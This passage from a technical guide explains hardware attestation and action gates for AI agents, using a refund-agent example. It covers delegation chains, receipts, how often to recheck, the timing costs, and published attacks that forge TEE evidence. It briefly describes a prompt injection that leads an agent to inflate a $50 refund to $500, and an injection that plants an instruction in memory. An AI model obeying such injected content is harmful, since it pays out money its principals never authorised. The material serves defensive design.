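The finance agent can confirm that the genuine refund agent sent the request, but not whether the marketplace's agent ran approved software or what the customer asked for. If a prompt injection made the marketplace's agent change a $50 claim to $500, the refund agent would pass on the wrong figure along with valid evidence about itself. Every check would succeed because each covers only one link in the chain.

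Forough and colleagues identify providing evidence for whole chains of agents as an open research problem. The protocols leave part of this problem to the designer. Since version 1.0.0 of A2A, an agent can pause mid-task to ask for authorisation, and the request passes back up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. According to AGNTCY, the specification deliberately does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it. The finance agent might treat a customer's approval of one refund as permission that lasts all afternoon.

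Sending the original request along the chain is a partial solution. The shopping assistant signs a request for at most 50 dollars on order 7731, and each later agent may tighten the request's limits but not loosen them. The gate then checks every signature back to the customer's and refuses the request for 500 dollars. This works only if somebody set a limit at the beginning. A customer who writes "my jacket arrived torn" has not named an amount, so one of the agents has to choose it, and the signatures don't show whether that agent chose well.

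A limit on the length of the chain is easier to enforce. Das's test policy permits at most three delegations, which keeps a request from passing through dozens of agents, but one bad agent can corrupt even a short chain. Omega offers stronger evidence because its final report covers the agent program, the model and the policies behind a result. It can do this for agents on its own platform, but the marketplace and the customer are unlikely to run their agents there.

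### Gates and receipts

Some systems produce signed evidence of an action, called a receipt, without controlling whether the action happens. Sokolov describes an action evidence package as a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the result was. New entries can only go at the end, and later changes are detectable.

The agent's own software writes this record, so an altered agent could write a false one and sign it correctly. Sokolov therefore has a TPM sign a hash of the result together with its measurements of the machine. An investigator can use those measurements to detect that the wrong model was running, even when a refund looks properly authorised in the record. In the emulated-TPM experiment described earlier, he also attached a forged result to a genuine TPM signature, and the verifier rejected it.

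The signature does not show that the model would produce the same answer again. Most models generate text partly at random, so an investigator who repeats the customer's message may get a different refund.

The Linux Foundation's TRACE, from August 2026, is another way of recording what happened, and does not by itself stop an action either.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce receipts for agents that use a model through another company's API. A notarised record of the TLS connection shows what the model's provider sent, so the operator of the agent's server cannot invent an answer and attribute it to the model. Calls with this proof typically took less than three times as long as direct calls. Users must still trust the provider to run the model it names, and the operator can still delay or suppress an answer.

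A receipt can become part of a gate if another component requires it before acting. For instance, the payment service could require a receipt before it pays. Without that requirement, the refund company will discover the mistaken 500-dollar refund only when somebody reads the record. It may then be able to recover the money from the customer, but a receipt will not restore a deleted customer database.

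## How often to repeat the check, and what it costs

If the refund company checks its server at 9 a.m. and the agent pays a refund at 3 p.m., the company is relying on six-hour-old evidence. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The action gate examines each refund as it arrives, but the agent, the gate's software and the machine they run on can all change during the day, so the company has to decide how often to check them again.

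### What can change in the gap

Forough and colleagues count freshness among nine security goals for agents, and they apply it to delegated permissions and returned results as well as to evidence. A repeated check detects only some of the changes that can make an earlier result out of date:

| Change after the first check | What would detect it |
|---|---|
| A customer's message plants a false instruction in the agent's memory | No hardware evidence, only a check on the resulting action |
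| The agent loads a new tool | New evidence, if measured software recorded the tool |
| A manager changes the refund policy | New evidence, if measured software recorded the new file, or a gate that compares version numbers |
| The operator updates the CPU's firmware | New evidence, which includes the current version |
| The manufacturer revokes the chip's certificate | A new revocation list |
| The company withdraws approval from an old build | The updated list of reference values |

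The last two changes happen away from the server. The verifier can catch them by rechecking the old evidence against the new lists. This requires no new data from the server, so the company can do it every few minutes.

### Why fresh evidence can repeat an old measurement

AMD's SEV-SNP specification defines the measurement in a report as the one "calculated at launch". If the company requests a second report hours after the first, the nonce and signature will differ, but the measurement will be the same whatever the agent has loaded in between.

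The second report is still useful because an operator can update the firmware while virtual machines are running, and the report gives both the current firmware version and the version at launch. It also contains an identifier that stays the same for the life of the virtual machine, so the company can confirm that it is still dealing with the machine that received its keys. The report also gives the firmware version the operator has committed to. The processor refuses updates below that version, but an operator may be able to roll back from a newer version it has not yet committed. The company should therefore apply its minimum version requirement to both the committed and current versions.

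Intel TDX has a fixed launch measurement too, which Linux kernel documentation (2025) calls MRTD, but its evidence also includes the four extendable registers mentioned earlier. A patch on Patchew (2025), a site that tracks proposed code changes, adds the function that Linux uses to extend them. New evidence contains the registers' latest values, but these change only when software inside the virtual machine records something. Repeating the check also cannot reveal certain settings that the operator chooses at the start, such as some of the processor details given to the virtual machine, because Intel (2025) lists them as never included in the evidence.

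Unless something in the virtual machine records changes after launch, an hourly check returns the same measurement 24 times a day. *PS-UIE* (2026), a paper on confidential virtual machines, notes that operating-system modules, services and other code can load after launch. It says there has been limited research on measuring this code.

Recording each program as it loads also leaves a gap, because an attacker might exploit a flaw to alter a program that is already in memory. The record would still show the original hash. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for Arm TrustZone, deals with this by hashing programs again when

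time now − time of last measurement > chosen interval.

If the new hash doesn't match the original, the system blocks the program's next call or raises an alert, depending on its policy. PDRIMA hashes only the parts of a program that should never change, so it cannot protect the refund agent's growing memory.

An attacker who knows the schedule could also restore the original code just before each new hash. Checking at random times makes this harder. Restoring the code does not undo an entry in an extendable register.

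### Where the time goes

The delay from one complete check is roughly

evidence + network travel + verification + policy decision + key release.

Some of these parts can overlap. Key release adds at least one more message, but it is necessary only when the agent needs a new key. The measurements below do not include it.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, measured how long it takes to produce and verify evidence for a chat agent in a Nitro Enclave. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured how long AMD processors take to sign reports when several programs request one at once. The Intel TDX and TPM figures come from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which uses both to show that a virtual machine is running in a particular operator's data centre. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds an NVIDIA H200 GPU to the check. *TPM-Attest* (2026) is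 about detecting cheating in computer games, but it gives an unusually clear breakdown of the delay on a desktop computer.

| Hardware and source | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclave on an m5.xlarge server (Jin and colleagues) | Producing evidence, then verifying it | 97.8 ms, then 5.1 ms |
| AMD SEV-SNP with ten simultaneous requests (*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*) | Producing a report | About 4.4 ms for the first, 44 ms for the tenth |
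| Intel TDX on Google Cloud (*Proof of Cloud*) | Obtaining evidence | About 50 ms |
| Intel TDX on a local server (*Proof of Cloud*) | Obtaining evidence | About 1.1 s |
| Hardware TPM and virtual TPM (*Proof of Cloud*) | Producing a signed report | About 0.55 s and 0.3 s |
| Intel TDX with an H200 (*EnclaveX*) | From the request to the verifier's result, without network travel | 1.16 s |
| AMD processors with an H100, running Omega (Bodea and colleagues) | Attesting the platform, the model and the agent | 8.3 s, 15.6 s and 1.6 s |
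| TPM in an Intel desktop (*TPM-Attest*) | The whole exchange, first and later times | 15.0 s and 2.98 s |

These figures cover different steps, so they can't be used to rank the platforms. Set-up matters a lot, though, since TDX took over twenty times as long on the local server as on Google Cloud. *Proof of Cloud* suggests caching and host configuration as likely reasons. The EnclaveX figure is probably a little low, because the researchers stored the certificates in advance and skipped the check of Intel's signature, which their pre-production hardware did not support.

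On the desktop, the TPM took 2.1 seconds to sign, and network travel and verification together took 0.7 seconds. Reading a log of about 8,000 entries took 12.2 seconds the first time and 0.18 seconds later, because the software then processed just the new entries. This caching doesn't make the evidence older, since the TPM still signs a new report each time. Most of Omega's 15.6 seconds for the model probably goes to hashing its weights, and the company can avoid rehashing them if something else prevents them from changing.

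The policy decision usually takes up a small part of the total time (40 milliseconds in Omega, for example), but the gate has to make it for every action, even if the company attests the machine only once a day.

### The steady slowdown inside a TEE

A check takes time only when it runs, but memory encryption and protected connections slow the agent continuously. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared confidential and ordinary runs on one server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. A well-configured system answered requests 1 to 3% more slowly in confidential mode. Some standard configurations lost 30 to 40% of their performance, and training lost 10 to 13%.

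The large losses came mainly from the way software gives work to the GPU. Each instruction that starts a piece of work took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, each piece of text needed about 181 of these instructions and took 2.41 times as long to produce as in ordinary mode. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence and sent it to the GPU as one instruction, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Encrypted traffic between GPUs causes a separate loss, which is a reason not to spread a model over more GPUs than it needs. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so results from other groups would be useful.

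Other measurements are less favourable. With the fairly small Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, *EnclaveX* reports a throughput loss of 35 to 63%, which was smallest when the GPU answered many requests together. Bodea and colleagues found a difference of less than 3% on an H100, but they sent only one request a second, so the GPU may have had enough spare capacity to hide a larger loss. But the wait for the first piece of text rose from 22.7 to 31.8 milliseconds.

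On the Nitro system, answers took 25 to 38% longer inside the enclave, even though the language model ran elsewhere. Jin and colleagues attribute this to encryption and to the programs that relay network traffic. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small server that could run the same agent without an enclave. That is about $1,680 a year instead of $91. The enclave needs the larger server because its entire operating system and software have to fit in memory.

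Starting a protected machine also adds a one-off delay. Bodea and colleagues' figures imply that an ordinary confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start. A refund company that starts its agent once a day will barely notice this, but the delay would be a serious problem if the company started a new virtual machine for every customer.

### Two hundred actions in ten minutes

Suppose the refund agent runs on the Nitro system and performs 200 actions in ten minutes, or 20 a minute. Producing and verifying evidence takes 97.8 + 5.1 = 102.9 milliseconds. If the company does this before every action, the checks add

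200 × 0.1029 seconds ≈ 20.6 seconds.

If it checks once a minute, they add

10 × 0.1029 seconds ≈ 1 second,

but there is then a gap of up to 60 seconds, in which the agent can perform about 20 actions.

These totals don't include network travel time. If sending the evidence and receiving the result takes 50 milliseconds, checking every action adds 10 seconds, and checking once a minute adds half a second.

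The steady slowdown adds more time than either checking schedule. Jin and colleagues' agent took 0.48 to 0.78 seconds longer to produce an answer inside the enclave. If each action follows one answer, that adds 96 to 156 seconds over 200 actions. A company with this system would save more time by reducing the slowdown than by skipping checks. On slow hardware, skipping checks would save more. At the desktop TPM's 2.98 seconds per check, 200 checks would take 596 seconds, almost the entire ten minutes.

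### Ways to save time

The company can reduce the delay in several ways, shown here for the same 200 actions on the Nitro system:

| Method | Checks | Time spent on checks | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new check before each action | 200 | 20.6 s | Speed |
| A signed result that is valid for one minute | 10 | 1.0 s | A change can go unnoticed for about 20 actions |
| One check per ten-minute session | 1 | 0.1 s | A change can go unnoticed for about 200 actions |
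| One check after every five actions | 40 | 4.1 s | Up to five actions take effect before the check |
| A check while the model writes each answer | 200 | 20.6 s, mostly hidden | The evidence is a few seconds old |
| Strict checks for ten large refunds only | 10 | 1.0 s | The other 190 actions rely on older evidence |

A short-lived result is a passport of the kind described earlier. If the verifier issues it at 10:00:00, it still works at 10:00:59, even if the manufacturer revoked the chip's certificate in between. The relying party can prevent this by also checking a list of cancelled tokens, but that requires another connection for every action, which removes much of the saving.

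If the check runs only once per session, a session can last much longer than the designer expected. Gu and colleagues note that in TLSLatch, later requests on an accepted connection rely on the original decision, and that renewing the connection's encryption keys does not renew the evidence. An agent that keeps its connection to the payment service open for three days could still be relying on Monday's check on Thursday. The company should set a maximum length for each connection.

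Batching helps most when many requests are waiting for the same hardware. An AMD processor signs reports one at a time, so ten reports take about 44 milliseconds, while one report covering all ten requests would take about 4.4. The 2cVM paper suggests that a virtual TPM might handle many requests better, but the one tested in *Proof of Cloud* took about 300 milliseconds per report. The company should therefore measure a virtual TPM's speed under load before relying on it.

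The gate can check a batch before or after its actions take effect. If it holds refunds until it has five, it checks every refund before paying it, but at 20 actions a minute the first customer waits about 12 extra seconds. If it pays immediately and checks afterwards, nobody waits, but the check can detect a bad refund and not prevent it. TLSLatch's batch mode has the same weakness.

Running the check in parallel with other work, as TLSLatch does during the TLS handshake, requires the smallest compromise. The refund company could start a check when the model begins to write an answer. The model takes about two seconds and the check takes a tenth of a second, so the check will normally finish first. However, its evidence cannot include a hash of the answer, because the answer isn't finished yet. Jin and colleagues' system includes that hash, so it must wait until the agent has finished.

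Limiting strict checks to selected actions saves time and still covers the most harmful ones, provided the company chooses them well. Price alone is a poor guide, because deleting a customer database costs nothing at the time but may be impossible to undo. An intruder may also stay just below the limit and pay fifty refunds of 99 dollars if strict checks start at 100. The gate should therefore keep a running total and require a new check when the total reaches a limit.

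### Setting the interval

The company can work out an interval from the harm that one action can do:

1. List the actions the agent can take and estimate the most that each could cost. If nobody can undo an action, require a new check before it, whatever the interval.
2. Find the highest rate at which the gate or the payment service would accept these actions. The agent's usual rate is too low, because an intruder has no reason to keep to it.
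3. Decide how much the company could bear to lose between two checks.
4. Divide that sum by the cost of one action times the highest rate, then subtract the time it takes to run the check and cut off the agent:

   longest interval = bearable loss ÷ (cost per action × actions per minute) − reaction time.

5. Confirm that new evidence would reveal the change the company fears. If it would not, a shorter interval does not help, and the company needs to measure more or set stricter rules at the gate.
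6. Time the check on the company's own hardware at the busiest hour.
7. Make the payment credential expire at the end of each interval, so that a missed check stops payments automatically.

If each refund is at most $50, the payment service accepts 20 a minute and the company can bear to lose $1,000, the formula gives 1,000 ÷ (50 × 20) = 1 minute. Subtracting a reaction time of five seconds means the company should check every 55 seconds. If the payment service accepted 200 refunds a minute, the formula would give 6 seconds, and the company would have to check every second. Having the payment service limit refunds to 20 a minute takes far fewer resources than checking that often.

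A refund limit of 500 dollars also reduces the interval to one second, even at 20 refunds a minute. These refunds arrive about three seconds apart, so the company should check before each one. If the check is too slow for that, the company should lower the refund limit or the rate.

The formula assumes that the first check after a change detects it. If a check might miss the change, the company should allow for losses over several intervals.

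### What "real time" can mean

For a chat reply, "real time" can mean that the check finishes within the wait the customer already expects. Jin and colleagues' agent took two to three seconds to answer, and one of its guardrails, which looked up facts on the web, took another 20 seconds. An extra tenth of a second for evidence would be hard to notice. If the check protects the customer's message, it still has to finish before the app sends that message.

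For a payment, the order of events matters more than speed, since most customers can wait a second or two for a refund. The check has to succeed before the money moves, and the approval must not expire while the check runs. Approvals in Das's test program last ten seconds, which would be long enough for the EnclaveX check but not for attesting Omega's model again.

For a machine controller, "real time" means meeting every deadline. A controller that adjusts a motor every 10 milliseconds could miss about 55 adjustments if it waited for the hardware TPM in *Proof of Cloud*. Even a 4.4-millisecond AMD report would use almost half of each cycle, and ten simultaneous requests would take longer than four cycles. The designer has to plan for the slowest check, not the average one, because a single late instruction can damage the machine. *SMARM+* (2026), a study of attestation for small real-time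 devices, cites several earlier papers on how attestation conflicts with these deadlines.

The controller should therefore run its checks at start-up, during planned stops or on a separate processor that cannot delay the control program. A failed controller check also needs a different response from a failed refund check. Cutting the power could make a robot arm drop whatever it is holding, so the controller should first move the arm to a safe position and then refuse new work.

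## When hardware evidence can be forged

Repeating the check doesn't protect the refund company if someone can forge the signed report. Since December 2024, researchers have published at least a dozen attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Several produce false evidence that can pass every step on the verifier's list, from the certificates to the nonce.

### What the evidence depends on

Evidence is reliable only if four things are true:

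- The signing key has stayed secret. Anyone who copies it can sign a report on any computer, with whatever measurement and nonce the verifier expects.
- The firmware is correct. It keeps the measurement until the chip signs it, so a flaw can let an attacker replace the measurement first.
- The manufacturer built the chip honestly. A verifier could not tell from a report that the factory had kept copies of its chips' keys.
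- The manufacturer's certificate service certifies only genuine keys. People who tricked it into certifying a key of their own could invent a chip.

An attacker who can only replace the measurement still needs the attacked chip to sign each report, whereas one with a stolen key can answer thousands of verifiers from a laptop, without the chip.

Suppose the refund company accepts any genuine Intel chip that reports the approved build. A dishonest operator could buy a second-hand server with the same kind of processor, extract its key in a workshop and answer the company's nonce with a forged report, all without tampering with the servers the company rents. The company's key server would then send the payment credential to a machine without a TEE. The same stolen key would work against every other company with this rule until the manufacturer revoked the key's certificate, and the manufacturer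 might never learn of the theft.

The damage is much smaller if the verifier knows which chips to expect. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties the signing key to the permanent ID of the chip it came from. The forged report can therefore be traced to the second-hand server, which is not on the company's list.

### Attacks through the memory

Intel and AMD encrypt a TEE's memory, but on their current server processors the result depends on only three things:

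encrypted data = E(key, address, data).

Nothing in this formula changes with time, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Someone watching the memory can see when a value repeats, and may be able to work out secrets from the pattern. If someone puts back an old value, it also decrypts normally, because the processor can't tell it from the latest one. Sakurai writes that a real fix requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware. Intel's SGX for ordinary PCs varied the encryption with every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

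Most of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system or hypervisor, which a dishonest operator already has. The costs below are the researchers' own figures. DDR4 is an older kind of server memory than DDR5.

| Attack | Platforms | Access and cost of equipment | What the attacker could do | Response |
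|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software control and usually brief access to a memory module; about $10 | Change protected memory and forge evidence | AMD released firmware that checks the memory at start-up |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Software control and brief physical access; about $50 | Read SGX memory and forge AMD evidence | No fix; outside both companies' threat models |
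| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Software control and physical access; about $1,000 | Steal the key that signs evidence | No fix; outside Intel's threat model |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Software control and physical access; under $1,000 | Steal secrets, including keys that sign evidence | No fix planned |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Software control and one brief visit; $159 in parts | Read and change TDX memory and forge TDX evidence | Outside both companies' threat models |

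Battering RAM soon got around the fix for BadRAM, using a board that behaves normally during the start-up check and interferes only afterwards. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the researchers used the board to make AMD's security processor attest to the integrity of a virtual machine with a backdoor.

TEE.fail is more serious for a verifier because software updates don't help. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, quotes the researchers as saying they extracted signing keys from fully updated machines "in trusted status". Since neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, the refund company can't solve the problem by requiring newer firmware.

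In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a board that drops selected memory writes, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel TDX, they gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the processor signed a valid report with the false measurement. This worked even with Intel's stronger memory protection, which would stop the attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines. With the default protection, they could also switch a victim's machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the victim's evidence looked the same afterwards. The effect on AMD's processors is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

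### Evidence from confidential GPUs

TEE.fail also affected checks on GPUs. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use the stolen signing keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without TEE protection. The keys came from the CPU, and the published accounts do not describe anyone extracting a GPU's own key. The interposers fit the server's memory slots, whereas the H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU.

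The attack succeeds because the verifier relies on the CPU's evidence to show that approved software collected the GPU's report. An attacker who can forge that evidence can submit a genuine report from a GPU that never handles the refund agent's data. If the company doubts the CPU, a valid NVIDIA signature therefore gives it little assurance.

### Attacks through software alone

AMD's processors contain a small separate processor, the Platform Security Processor, which sets up SEV-SNP and produces its reports. It shares an internal data network with the main processor cores and the memory, and start-up firmware from the server's maker configures part of that network. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious firmware could misdirect the security processor's writes, so that it never properly set up the table that keeps the hypervisor out of protected memory. An attacker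 could then read and change a customer's data, forge evidence and turn on debugging without SEV-SNP detecting it.

This attack requires no equipment purchases and no physical access to the server. SEV-SNP is supposed to stop it, because AMD tells customers that they need not trust the hypervisor or the server maker's firmware. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time.

The same group at ETH Zurich published more attacks of this kind in Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's *BreakFAST* (2026), Schlüter and Shinde's *Staleus* (2026) and *Mior* (2026). *SKYFALL* instead recovers data left in the processor's cache. The patch dates for Mior and Skyfall come from The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

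| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker could do | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked, April 2026 | The hypervisor and start-up firmware | Read and change memory, forge evidence | Accepted the flaw and issued an advisory |
| BreakFAST, May 2026 | The hypervisor | Forge evidence, turn on debugging | Accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
| Staleus, August 2026 | The hypervisor | Read and change memory in a machine that passes attestation | Accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
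| Mior, November 2026 | The hypervisor and start-up firmware | Read and change memory, forge evidence | Released security firmware dated 12 August; planned platform firmware for December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | The hypervisor | Read data | Released processor microcode dated 12 August; planned platform firmware for November |

Schlüter and Shinde trace Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus to three different causes, so a server with the fix for one may still be vulnerable to the others. The researchers told AMD about BreakFAST on 26 September 2025 and published it on 12 May 2026. For those seven and a half months, a verifier with only public information had no reason to refuse an affected server.

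Intel's processors have a similar internal network. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying it but found this infeasible because Intel's checks on it are proprietary and undocumented. The longer list of recent software attacks on AMD is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer, since AMD published more for researchers to examine.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. AMD's chips derive a new signing key for each firmware version, so a key stolen under old firmware normally becomes useless once verifiers require the new version. This attack extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives those keys. Someone with the seed can also calculate the keys for newer versions, so verifiers cannot exclude that chip by requiring newer firmware.

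Some attacks leave the evidence accurate but change what happens afterwards. StackWarp, made public in January 2026, lets a malicious operator run its own code inside a protected virtual machine that started correctly. AMD had released the main fixes in July and October 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of the researchers also advised operators to consider turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, on sensitive machines. SEV-SNP reports show whether hyperthreading is on, so the refund company's policy can require it to be off.

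### When physical attacks are out of scope

A threat model defines which attackers a product should resist. AMD plans no fixes for TEE.fail because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP", according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD takes the same position on attacks like Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel also regards DDRop as outside its threat model, according to SC Media.

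The position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears other tenants, remote intruders or the operator's software administrators. Suppose the refund company rents from a large cloud provider that keeps its servers in a guarded building and lets few employees open a rack. A technician who controls the hypervisor from another city can't install a circuit board, so the refund company has real protection from that technician, provided the firmware is up to date.

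Guards offer no protection when the operator is the suspect, because the operator decides who enters the building. A small hosting firm could install a $159 board in its own server after hours. When a project rents computers from strangers over the internet, those strangers have unlimited time with the hardware. An AI chip's owner has the same access when trying to defeat a licensing scheme. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a dishonest contractor might install the board, someone might install it while the server is in transit, or a government might compel the operator to give it access.

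Much of the disagreement comes from how people describe these products. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that a TEE can keep the cloud provider from seeing a computation. But the provider always has physical access, and physical attacks are out of scope. An accurate description would be that the hardware protects customers from the provider's software and remote staff, but customers still have to trust the provider's control of the building.

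AMD made an exception to its own rule when *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* listed fixes from December 2025 as an extra layer of defence, although it says the reported attack needs physical access and falls outside the threat model. A firmware update could mitigate that flaw. Fixing the weakness in memory encryption requires new processors, so a change to AMD's threat model would not by itself protect servers already in use.

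### Why severity scores understate these attacks

Severity scores usually follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which adds a number for impact to a number for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. In version 3.1, the exploitability number includes a factor of 0.85 if the attacker can work over a network and only 0.2 if the attacker has to touch the machine.

An easy attack that lets the attacker read and change all of a system's data scores 9.1 if anyone can carry it out over a network. The score falls to 6.1 if the attack needs physical access, and to 5.5 if the attacker must also be an administrator, even though the impact is the same.

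These deductions make sense for an office computer, because few attackers can touch it. A suspected cloud operator can both touch and administer the server, so the score goes down for conditions that this attacker already meets. BadRAM's 5.3 is an average risk across all possible attackers, and the risk from a dishonest operator is much higher.

A flaw outside the threat model may get no score. AMD's notice on TEE.fail, for example, doesn't give one. AMD (2026) rated a flaw in an on-chip debugging interface as reachable over a network and scored it 8.7 under CVSS version 4.0. CacheWarp, an earlier software attack that let an operator break into SEV-SNP machines, scored 6.5 under version 3. If the refund company's monitoring software reported only flaws that scored 7 or more, the company would learn about the debugging flaw but not about CacheWarp or TEE.fail.

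### Updates and revocation

For a flaw that firmware can fix, the verifier should raise its minimum version as soon as the operator can install the update. Such updates change both AMD's and Intel's signing keys, so keys stolen under the old version also become useless in most cases. But parts of a fix can arrive at different times. AMD's security firmware for Mior was dated August, while the platform firmware was due in December, and customers then have to get the platform firmware from their server's maker.

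The company must also find out which value in the evidence proves that the fix is installed. SEV-SNP does not verify the server maker's start-up firmware, so the report doesn't show whether the operator installed a firmware update or only claimed to. For the physical flaw that AMD fixed in December 2025, AMD lists a bit in the report's platform information next to each fixed version, and a verifier that checked only version numbers would miss that bit.

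Revocation works against a stolen key only once the theft is known, and it takes time to reach every verifier. It is also a poor answer to a flaw shared by every chip of a generation, because revoking them all would stop thousands of honest customers' servers.

### TEE Anchor

A company can keep its own list of acceptable chips, but it still has to learn where each chip is. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026 by Ao Sakurai of the Japanese company Acompany, lets an organisation vouch that a machine is in its custody. It works like this:

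1. The organisation reads a machine's permanent chip ID from a report or a manufacturer's certificate, after checking the manufacturer's signature.
2. It puts the ID into a certificate of its own, signs it and publishes it.
3. A verifier first checks the machine's evidence in the ordinary way. It then checks the organisation's certificate and compares the two chip IDs.
4. If the organisation sells a machine or stops trusting it, it revokes the certificate itself without waiting for the manufacturer.

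If an attacker extracts a key from a second-hand server and presents the cloud operator's published certificate with a forged report, the two IDs will differ, so the verifier will refuse.

Sakurai tested the extra verification step on rented servers. It added about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, or 36% of the ordinary verification time. On SGX it added 5.5 milliseconds, which was only 4.5% because that test also contacted a remote verifier. Checking the organisation's revocation list added less than a millisecond. Issuing a certificate took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds, and an organisation needs to do this only once per machine. The tool also supports AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA, although the CCA test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

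These results show that the method is fast, but its security depends on assumptions that the tests did not examine. Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, and does not cover tampering before delivery. The organisation must also revoke a machine's certificate promptly when the machine leaves the building, since the certificate records only that the machine once belonged there.

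The larger problem is that the signer may not be trustworthy. If the refund company suspects its cloud operator, the operator's certificate is only the operator's own word. The company could ask an independent auditor to inspect the servers and sign instead, but someone can still install a board between inspections.

Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor would also make relay attacks on TLS connections much harder, because a TEE's private key leaks only through physical access. He sets aside bugs in the protected software and unknown flaws in the TEE itself. The 2026 attacks on AMD make his claim about key leaks hard to accept as a general rule, since an administrator could have used Fabricked on a properly endorsed server without entering the building.

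Sakurai compares the design with several alternatives, including these five:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD certifies a signing key for a registered cloud provider | Covers only SEV-SNP and is meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| The design in *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud operator, through a TPM | Adds a TPM that may have flaws of its own, and takes longer |
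| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, through a shared register | New entries need a majority vote and costly checks, such as members witnessing the machine in person |
| SPIRE, software that issues identities to programs | A server run by the organisation, which checks the hardware evidence first | Later verifiers have to trust that server, because they do not check the evidence themselves |

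The Alliance's register is the most useful of these when the operator is under suspicion, because other organisations have to agree, but it is also the slowest way to add a server.

### Evidence from two vendors

A company can also require two kinds of hardware, so that breaking one is not enough. To protect a decryption key k, the company picks a random number a and calculates

b = k ⊕ a,

where ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. Neither a nor b reveals anything about k alone. The company releases a to an Intel machine and b to an AMD machine, each after its own check.

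A machine has to combine the two numbers before it can use k to decrypt anything, and it then holds the whole key. The method therefore gives little protection to customer records that the agent has to read. It works better for payments, because the payment service could require one signature from an Intel machine and another from an AMD machine, and neither machine would hold both signing keys.

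The machines should also be in different buildings under different operators. TEE.fail affected both manufacturers' processors, so one dishonest operator hosting both machines could attack each of them. The refund agent's CPU and GPU don't count as independent checks, even though they come from different vendors, because the GPU's evidence depends on the CPU's.

### What to demand after a disclosure

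When researchers publish a new attack, the refund company's verifier and the people who run it should go through the following steps:

1. Find out whether the attack reads memory, changes memory, forges a measurement or steals a signing key, and whether it needs physical access. Use the description, not the severity score.
2. List the affected processors and compare them with the chip IDs of the rented servers.
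3. Ask the manufacturer which version number, setting or bit in the evidence proves that the fix is active. Require that value, and refuse reports that lack it.
4. If no fix exists, accept only listed chips with an endorsement of their custody from someone the company trusts. If nobody can give one, withhold the most valuable secrets or move them to other hardware.
5. Download new revocation lists and remove any suspect chip from the company's own list at once.
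6. Cancel results that the verifier issued before the policy changed, and demand new evidence with a new nonce.
7. Restart the agent from its approved image on an updated server. An intruder who was already inside the virtual machine may survive a firmware update that leaves the machine running.
8. Replace the payment credential and any other keys that the company released to affected machines. Investigate separately whether anyone has copied customer records.
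9. Review signed receipts from affected chips. A thief with the signing key can write a receipt with an earlier date, so the company should look for a copy or timestamp that somebody else recorded before the theft.

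## What a passed check shows about the agent's behaviour

Suppose the refund company's verifier has accepted genuine evidence, the nonce is new, and the chip is on the list of rented servers. The agent then pays a customer 500 dollars. To conclude that the payment was right, the company has to accept five claims, some of which the hardware supports better than others.

| Claim | What supports it | What the company still has to judge |
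|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | The manufacturer's certificates | Whether to rely on the manufacturer |
| The chip loaded this code | The measurement | Whether the code does what it should |
| The code received this message and produced this refund request | A signed hash of both, if the measured code adds one | Whether the message was true |
| The code applied this policy to the request | The measurement of the gate or guardrail, and the policy file's hash | Whether the policy is any good |
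| The refund was acceptable | No hardware evidence | Whether the customer returned the item and was owed the money |

A computer can check the first two claims by comparing numbers. The third and fourth also require someone to read the code, because a signed hash of a message is only as reliable as the program that calculated it. The fifth depends on whether a coat has arrived in a warehouse, which no processor can measure.

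### Known code and good code

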